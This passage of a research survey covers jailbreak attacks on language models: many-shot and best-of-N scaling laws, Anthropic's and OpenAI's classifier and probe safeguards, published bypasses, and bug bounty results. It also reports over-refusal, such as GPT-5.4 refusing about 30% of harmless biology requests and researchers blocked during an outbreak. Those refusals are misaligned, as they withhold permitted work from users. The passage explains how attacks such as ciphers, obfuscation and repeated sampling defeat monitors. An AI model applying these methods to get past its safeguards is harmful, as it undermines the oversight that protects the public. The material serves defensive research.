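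Later work has challenged the conclusion that training cannot change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 examples that ended in a safe reply. On three of their four test sets, the curve became flat or turned slightly upwards. At 48 examples, jailbreaks almost disappeared, and over-refusal also fell. The longer attacks in the training data may explain the difference from Anil's result, but the two studies also used different models.

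They also tried removing the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. This alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of the four sets. Anil and colleagues found that changing those labels did not affect the slope and, if anything, helped the attacker, so the value of this filter seems to depend on the model.

On the fourth set, the slope shrank but did not reach zero. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as about four times the model's context window, but other researchers have since run the same family of models at four times that length.

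### Contexts of 100,000 tokens and more

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 requests that models had refused when asked plainly, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. With a role-play instruction at the start of the prompt, the success rate peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A single power law cannot describe this pattern, although Kim and colleagues measured success rates and Anil's law is about probabilities.

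The length of the examples mattered more than their content. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text worked. Kim and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not the only cause, because a model copying its examples should not learn to answer dangerous questions from harmless ones. They suggest that very long inputs weaken safety behaviour in general. Length alone does not explain the results, though, because the models mostly resisted when the opening instruction was a safe one.

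Length also affects refusals when nobody is trying to break them. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, a set of harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material added to the prompt. The effects went in opposite directions:

| Model | Stated context window | What happened to refusals as random text was added |
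|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80%, to 10% according to the paper's abstract and to half the starting rate according to its main text |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Fell slightly, then jumped near the maximum length |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high |

Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks, because it also lost the ability to do them. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half. An attacker gains little from a prompt so long that the model can no longer do the task. GPT-5's refusals suggest that long contexts need not weaken safety training, but filler text is a much milder test than hundreds of chosen examples. Hadeliya and colleagues note that the model providers' filters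 could have affected the results.

### Trying the same request thousands of times

Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on repeated attempts and needs no long prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a harmful request, such as odd capital letters and scrambled characters, sent each version to the model, and had another model grade the reply. They stopped when an attempt succeeded or after N attempts. The method extends to images and speech, where the changes include different fonts or background noise. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, with up to 10,000 attempts at each in text and 7,200 in the other formats.

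| Target | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama 8B | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 8B with Circuit Breakers | 52% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cygnet (a commercial system with several defences) | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

A single plain request had worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so both would have looked nearly perfect in a test with one attempt per request. Even with a limit of 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half of them for GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

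Whether these figures show a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. An attacker can reuse the procedure but not the prompts, because resending a successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The attack would therefore not qualify for OpenAI's bounty, which requires a single prompt. FAR.AI's threshold of 75% of requests is a closer match, and two of the commercial models in the table exceed it. However, Hughes and colleagues counted any reply with relevant harmful information, even an incomplete one, and an attacker would still have to find the useful answer among thousands of replies.

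Hughes and colleagues found that the results followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests with 100 attempts and 40% with 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 1.609 and 0.916, so ten times as many attempts multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.569. That gives b = −log₁₀(0.569), or about 0.24. Another tenfold increase multiplies 0.916 by 0.569, giving 0.522, which corresponds to a success rate of e^(−0.522), or about 59%, at 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues used this method to forecast success rates at the full number of attempts from results at 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models.

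The value of b was similar for many models, while a differed widely. If b stays at 0.24, a defence that doubles a forces the attacker to make about 17 times as many attempts for the same result. That is a real obstacle, but it is the same kind of protection that refusal training gave against many-shot prompts. A reader of the post announcing *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, asked whether any defence changes the exponent, b. The experiments show that the attacker can change b, since randomly altering the request produced a much steeper curve than repeating it unchanged.

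The two attacks also work together. Adding many-shot examples to the prompts cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

### How far the curve can be trusted

If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, an attack that broke 20% of requests in 100 attempts would break 89% in 1,000. The actual success rate rises more slowly because the easier requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones.

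Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecast on this observation. They assumed that the requests' individual chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and showed that the failure rate then shrinks as a power of N:

1 − success rate = c · N^(−α)

This α is unrelated to the one in the many-shot law. The formula is almost the same as Hughes's when success is close to 100% and differs from it at lower rates. For the invented attack, the two give:

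| Attempts per request | Hughes and colleagues' formula | Feng and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 75% |

The formulas agree closely within the range that researchers usually test but diverge beyond it, so a forecast far past the data depends heavily on the choice of formula. Feng and colleagues forecast well over a shorter range, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Across three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12.04 points, because it assumed that a request that had resisted 100 attempts would always resist.

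In the same experiments, random text changes succeeded within 1,000 attempts on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, according to one automatic grader, and on 89% according to another. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Random text changes did worse than a rival attack with one attempt per request but better with 15.

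Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that on weaker models an optimised prompt, such as a GCG string, can change how attack success grows with repeated attempts, from a slow power law to a much faster exponential. The power law holds when some requests are almost perfectly safe. If an attack gives even the hardest request a 10% chance of a harmful answer, 44 attempts will all fail only about 1% of the time. For a stronger OpenAI model, the power law still held with optimised prompts.

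Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, suggests that the switch to exponential growth may come from the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once only that request is left, failures shrink exponentially. Biroli also argues that there was never a clean power law, because the exponent drifts upwards as the number of attempts grows. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then underestimate the attacker's success, which fits the way Hughes's forecasts fell short on vulnerable models. Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data at 100 or fewer. The tests covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial product.

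A grader that wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 harmless replies. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every reported success by hand. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a result for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, and recommends counting the distinct replies. Repeating a prompt a thousand times counts as only one attempt if the system always gives the same reply.

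### Filters and limits on attempts

Most of these curves describe models with refusal training and few other safeguards. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because built-in filters would have interfered with the measurements. The Cygnet result shows that repeated attempts can beat a system with more than one defence, but it does not show how the curve changes when a model is protected by the large classifiers that some developers now use.

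The effect of a classifier should depend on what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in 100, at random. Each attempt has a hundredth of its former chance of success, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts and the exponent stays the same. The invented attack would need 100,000 attempts to reach 40%. If the classifier instead recognises every answer to half of the requests, however they are worded, success can never exceed 50%, which is far stronger protection than requiring more attempts. A filter that reads the whole conversation should also find many-shot prompts easier to spot as they get longer, since each harmful example adds evidence. The harmless filler that Kim and colleagues used would not add such evidence, although the dangerous question would still be in the conversation.

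A limit on the number of requests caps an attacker's attempts but doesn't lower the success rate for a given number of attempts. Without other safeguards, the limit would have to be very low to work. Feng and colleagues tested a model trained to invent jailbreaks, which succeeded on 84% of the test requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 20 attempts at each, and many legitimate customers send more requests than that. A stricter limit on requests that trigger a refusal or a classifier would affect few ordinary users and would force a best-of-N attacker to spread failed attempts over many accounts.

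## Classifier safeguards and the tests made of them

Refusal training has proved hard to extend to unseen attacks. While building Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's first large classifier system, Sharma and colleagues found that the gains from training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They therefore left the model unchanged and put separate classifiers around it, which they could retrain when a new attack appeared.

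### From written rules to a working filter

The system starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English that describes what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading export controls. A much longer list covers harmless subjects such as household chemicals, common medicines and school chemistry. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would block harmless chemistry too.

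Writing enough training examples by hand would take too long, so Sharma and colleagues generated them with a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse. The model wrote requests in every category and then answers to those requests. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. They also gave the model descriptions of known jailbreaks and told it to invent more, including very long prompts and attacks spread over several messages. Training on weak attacks could make a classifier worse, so they advise checking that each invented attack works on an unrestricted model.

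Because the process needs no manual data collection, a developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating a new training set. But the classifier learns to recognise only the harms described in the rules.

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads a whole prompt and gives one verdict on it. The output classifier has to judge unfinished text, because users expect to watch an answer appear as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with the label y (1 if harmful, 0 if not), training minimises

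L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens)), summed over t = 1 to T.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate p moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps limit overfitting, and λ sets its weight. In use, only the highest estimate so far matters, because the answer stops as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. Training directly on the highest estimate can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues began by scoring every estimate separately and gradually shifted to scoring the highest.

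When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user may already have seen harmful content. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the classifiers blocked 96.7%. The researchers then cut each answer the output classifier had caught at the point where a user would have seen it stop, and had another model judge the visible part. That part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

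### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers that was built from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining published techniques with ciphers, translations and rewordings, and included some attacks meant specifically to defeat classifiers. All the prompts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. A subset of 5,681 used only techniques missing from the classifiers' training data.

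Classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, which was a lower bar than in Anthropic's bounty. No single technique got answers to all ten questions, so none was a universal jailbreak by the bounty's definition.

In a smaller comparison on a sample of prompts from the bounty, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% after adding the prototype's input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

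The 4.4% figure is probably a little low. The researchers set the blocking thresholds by searching for the combination that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, and they appear to have drawn the test from the same dataset. But they chose only two thresholds, so this overlap can't explain much of the twentyfold improvement.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. This filter covered only one narrow domain. The same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% under the bounty's wider rules, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

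The classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute needed for each answer. Conversations in the sample used for this estimate averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so input made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed. Smaller classifiers would have needed less compute but would have been less robust. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude model and found that robustness rose consistently with size, which fits the argument by Wei and colleagues that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects. However, larger classifiers increase the compute needed for every conversation, including the great majority in which nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

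### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed, and why

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from a team that again included Sharma, introduced the next system. The team began by attacking the older design, and two kinds of attack worked. Reconstruction attacks scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, and the model puts them back together. Obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Both exploited the separation of the two classifiers. The input classifier judged the prompt before the model reassembled the request, and the output classifier saw the answer without the question needed to interpret it.

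Disguising an attack makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. At the lowest score, it would be a poor guide for a novice. The researchers were not much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that others could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

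The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. A request split into fragments often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code word is easier to spot next to the prompt that introduced it. Human testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as in the older system. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the output and increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%.

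To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. It reads all traffic and passes on about 10%. The small classifier can flag conversations on weaker evidence because a false alarm leads to a check by the large classifier instead of a refusal. If reading a conversation takes 1 unit of compute with the large classifier and a third of a unit with the small one, the two stages together use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Newer models and better engineering also helped, and the total fell to less than a fifth of the compute used by the exchange classifier.

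In that calculation, the first stage accounts for about 77% of the computation, so it was the obvious stage to replace. An activation probe can do the same job with very little extra computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Probes can also react sooner. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites research in which they often detected high-stakes or deceptive exchanges earlier than classifiers that read text.

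The basic probe is a weighted sum of the activations turned into a probability, and the difficulty lies in training it. The training data have one label for each whole conversation, although most of a harmful conversation may be innocent. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns to weapons. An ordinary training loss pushes the probe to score that opening as 50% likely to be harmful, which would cause constant false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position in the text by

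w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the probe's raw score at position t (positive for harmful, negative for harmless), the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose τ is 1 and the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2. The third position gets 98.7% of the weight. If the conversation really is harmful, the probe pays almost nothing for having called the opening harmless. If the conversation is innocent, the probe pays heavily for the one confident mistake, as it should, since one flag is enough to end an answer. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a block.

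In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not used in training, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This nearly matched a text classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. The probe's errors overlapped less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' errors did with each other, so combining the probe with the text classifier worked better than using either alone. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. For those conversations, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score and the text classifier's.

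| System | Compute cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive version. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

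The 87% fall in refusals reported in the same announcement is the drop from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The table suggests that most of this drop came before the new architecture. The older design, with its thresholds reset for the comparison, refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. It is much more reliable than the 0.38%, which was based on about 19 conversations.

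### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's GPT-5.6 models, which are called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability. The arrangement covers biological and chemical misuse and cyberattacks. A fast topical classifier checks only whether each conversation concerns one of those subjects. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, matches the content to a written list of threats and blocks whatever is high-risk.

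Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack, while OpenAI's checks for a topic. Recognising a topic is easier, and an attacker has to hide it completely to avoid detection. However, a student's homework question about viruses also gets a second check, which uses more compute but should not lead to a refusal.

For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for activation probes. When these detect that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then blocks it or lets it continue. As in Anthropic's cascade, a false alarm from the component that uses less compute causes a short delay. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

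OpenAI measured how many dangerous cases the monitoring system catches, using a test set it made deliberately hard. The system caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Checking only the prompt caught 87.7% and 74.9%, and checking only the answer caught 89.7% and 79.8%. These numbers imply that a case counts as caught when either check flags it. If so, and if the two checks failed independently, together they would miss about 1% of the biology cases and 5% of the cyber cases. They actually missed 5% and 19%, so many of the cases that get past one check also get past the other. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer adds less than one percentage point, plausibly because the same code can serve an attacker or a defender, and neither the prompt nor the answer shows which.

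The other main part of OpenAI's preparation was an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 A100e GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one Nvidia A100 chip. The search used optimisation, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts at test time. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that each take up to hundreds of steps. This is a much harder test than asking forbidden questions, because the attack has to get past the safeguards repeatedly within one task while the model remains competent.

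With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability, unlike the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and this fell to zero for that attack after OpenAI added mitigations. The company plans to keep the search running while the model is in use, and concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It has also trained GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack by playing repeatedly against a defender, though so far GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection.

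The strength of the GPT-5.6 safeguards seems to come mainly from the layers around the model. When OpenAI tested Sol without these layers against attackers that adapt over a conversation, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

### What strictness costs

Lowering a classifier's score threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better classifier can improve this trade-off. The improved system refused 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and still let through fewer of the bounty's attacks. Sharma and colleagues caution that this comparison favours the improved system because the testers had never targeted it.

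OpenAI's tests of its models' own refusals in biology, before any monitor gets involved, show the trade over several releases. Each number is the share of replies that passed:

| Type of request | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse (passes if not unsafe) | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use (passes if not unsafe) | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
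| Harmless (passes if answered) | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four and refused about 30% of the harmless requests. Sol refuses about 1% of them, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. This division of labour looks reasonable if the monitors catch what the model now lets through, but it makes the system more dependent on them.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved the other way. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI admits that this gets in the way of legitimate users. The additional blocks may include a large share of harmless work, so the increase does not show that protection rose tenfold. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can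 apply for programmes with looser restrictions.

An average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly refusals fall across users. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of all traffic, and every refusal falls within the 1% of traffic that concerns biology or chemistry. One in twenty requests on those subjects is then refused, and no others are. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Such researchers have the most to gain from a capable model, and their questions look the most like an attacker's.

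Narrow rules limit false alarms, because each further domain that a developer defends adds more of them. Anthropic aimed the stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 only at certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Frontier Red Team*.

### Published attacks on guarded systems

Outside researchers have repeatedly bypassed layered safeguards. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page describes a July 2025 attack that defeated the filters of a research pipeline one layer at a time. The attack succeeded on 71% of catastrophic-risk requests, while conventional attacks succeeded on none, and FAR.AI followed it with recommendations for developers. The newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, although they were stronger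 than those of earlier OpenAI models, and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before launch. FAR.AI also found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk.

Attackers can also automate the search for a way past the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports universal jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and past GPT-5's input classifier for about $210 and 800,000 queries. On biological misuse questions not used in the search, the answers earned on average 68% of the available marks for technical detail with Anthropic's system, after some basic additional prompting, and 75.6% with OpenAI's. Both companies have since developed countermeasures specific to the attack.

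Those dollar figures cover only the queries. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account that repeatedly set off a classifier would probably lose access long before the search finished. UK AISI expects that improving the classifiers alone will not stop attacks of this kind, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

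The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the institute used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. At least in these systems, defeating the classifiers took most of the attacker's work.

Safeguards from mid-2026 have also had mixed results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. UK AISI's experts, however, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their tests of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI worked to mitigate each one.

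### What a developer's own test can show

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic can run a new classifier over a month of Claude's traffic and count the refusals, and OpenAI can switch off its own monitors to see what a jailbreak would have achieved without them. Comparisons like these are the most convincing published evidence because only the safeguard changes. The fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers, rather than some quirk of the prompts or the grader, stopped the attacks.

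The same fall is weak evidence that the classifiers would stop attacks not yet invented. No technique in the automated test got the model to answer all ten questions, but participants in Anthropic's public demonstration, which used the same kind of classifiers in the same domain, found a universal jailbreak within a week.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent evaluation, tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Fixed disguises almost never worked on either model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves in response to the model's replies, so testing only fixed disguises would have revealed very few weaknesses.

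A test can become less informative once the flaws it found are repaired. OpenAI's drop from 10% to zero shows that its mitigations stopped the jailbreak they targeted, but not how well the next-best jailbreak would work. Only a new search of similar size against the repaired system could show that. The 700,000 GPU hours measure effort, and a large search with the wrong methods can miss what a small one with the right method finds, as UK AISI's search, which cost a few hundred dollars, suggests.

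Developers also choose which testers to invite and which results to put first. Davies remarks that jailbreaking can look very hard in company papers and very easy on social media. In Anthropic's paper on the newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak from their bounty programme got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But a footnote adds that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

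## Bounty programmes and public attack contests

Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find security holes and report them privately. Anthropic opened one for universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2024, and other contests have followed. Unlike an automated test, a bounty lets people try their own ideas against a defence for as long as they like. The best result for a developer is that nobody succeeds, but how much that proves depends on who tried and for how long.

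### Anthropic's first programme

Anthropic ran the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic gave participants access to unreleased classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 who had time to spare, experience of attacking models and good ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. The researchers counted as active the 183 people who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

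These 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, on the low estimate, attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of them found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly in rewards that rose with the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of that was for surveys, at $50 each, in which participants reported their hours.

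Anthropic helped the attackers by describing the design of the defence to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. The attackers tried role play, encodings, text hidden in images, and harmful tasks split into harmless-looking pieces. Some used other language models to develop their attacks.

The best reports mostly relied on two tricks. Some entrants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got the model to write answers so long that the grader, which counted key facts, found enough of them. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, and conclude that entrants had mainly exploited the grading. The partial successes therefore overstate how much dangerous information leaked. Entrants also spent some of those 3,000 hours working out how to satisfy the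 grader, so the classifiers were tested less severely than the total implies.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic opened the improved classifiers to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025, with the eight questions arranged as levels. Very few of the people who tried it got far, as Sharma and colleagues reported afterwards:

| Stage reached | Participants |
|---|---|
| Tried the demonstration | 13,960 |
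| Passed at least one level | 339 |
| Passed seven levels | 6 |
| Passed all eight levels | 4 |
| Did so with a universal jailbreak | 1 |

The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic based its main figures on this group to focus on people with some skill at jailbreaking. All visitors together spent more than 10,000 hours, and including that time would nearly triple the number of hours per universal jailbreak.

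Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A team of two won the $20,000 prize, and a different entrant won the $10,000 prize. Anthropic also paid the other two finishers, bringing the total to $55,000. The most successful methods included role play, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and using ciphers to hide the answer from the output classifier.

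The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all gradings would have been different with a better grader, and it regraded submissions from the two people who had stopped one level short of the end. The problem probably had little effect, because most users who met it submitted again.

### Four campaigns against successive classifiers

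Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a second programme in 2025, for an updated version of the classifiers. The classifiers were part of the AI Safety Level 3 protections that the company was preparing for more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four campaigns against successive systems. The first, on classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was probably that programme. Each campaign had eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal jailbreak had to answer all eight at that level.

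| System attacked | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 33 hours on average (high-risk vulnerabilities) |
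| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours (high-risk vulnerability) |

Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks of the older design, which was similar to the one in the February demonstration. The two-stage cascade's clean result applies only to the bounty, since outside experts did break it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which probably means that many used automated tools.

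Most of the rule changes between campaigns helped the attackers. From the two-stage cascade onwards, Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with their scoring guides, and added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three quarters of an unguarded model's detail. A low number of breaks is therefore more impressive under the new rules than under the old ones. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. This gave testers less reason to report an attack that worked on six of the eight questions, and such attacks count as high-risk vulnerabilities in the table.

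### Bounties on released models

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems with AI Safety Level 3 protections. The programme also tests whether the company's monitoring detects attacks, and gives people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. Anthropic's report on those protections lists the bounty as one of the safeguards, along with classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response. It is unclear how many of the jailbreaks in the table above came through this programme.

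In 2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak rather than working from a fixed list of questions. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with four factors, one of which is the attack's breadth. The announcement mentions no prizes or results. Even a full list of submissions would be hard to compare with results from the earlier programmes, because attackers have no set task to complete or fail.

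OpenAI has run its own series of bounties on biological misuse, all open only to testers it has vetted:

| Announced | Target | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
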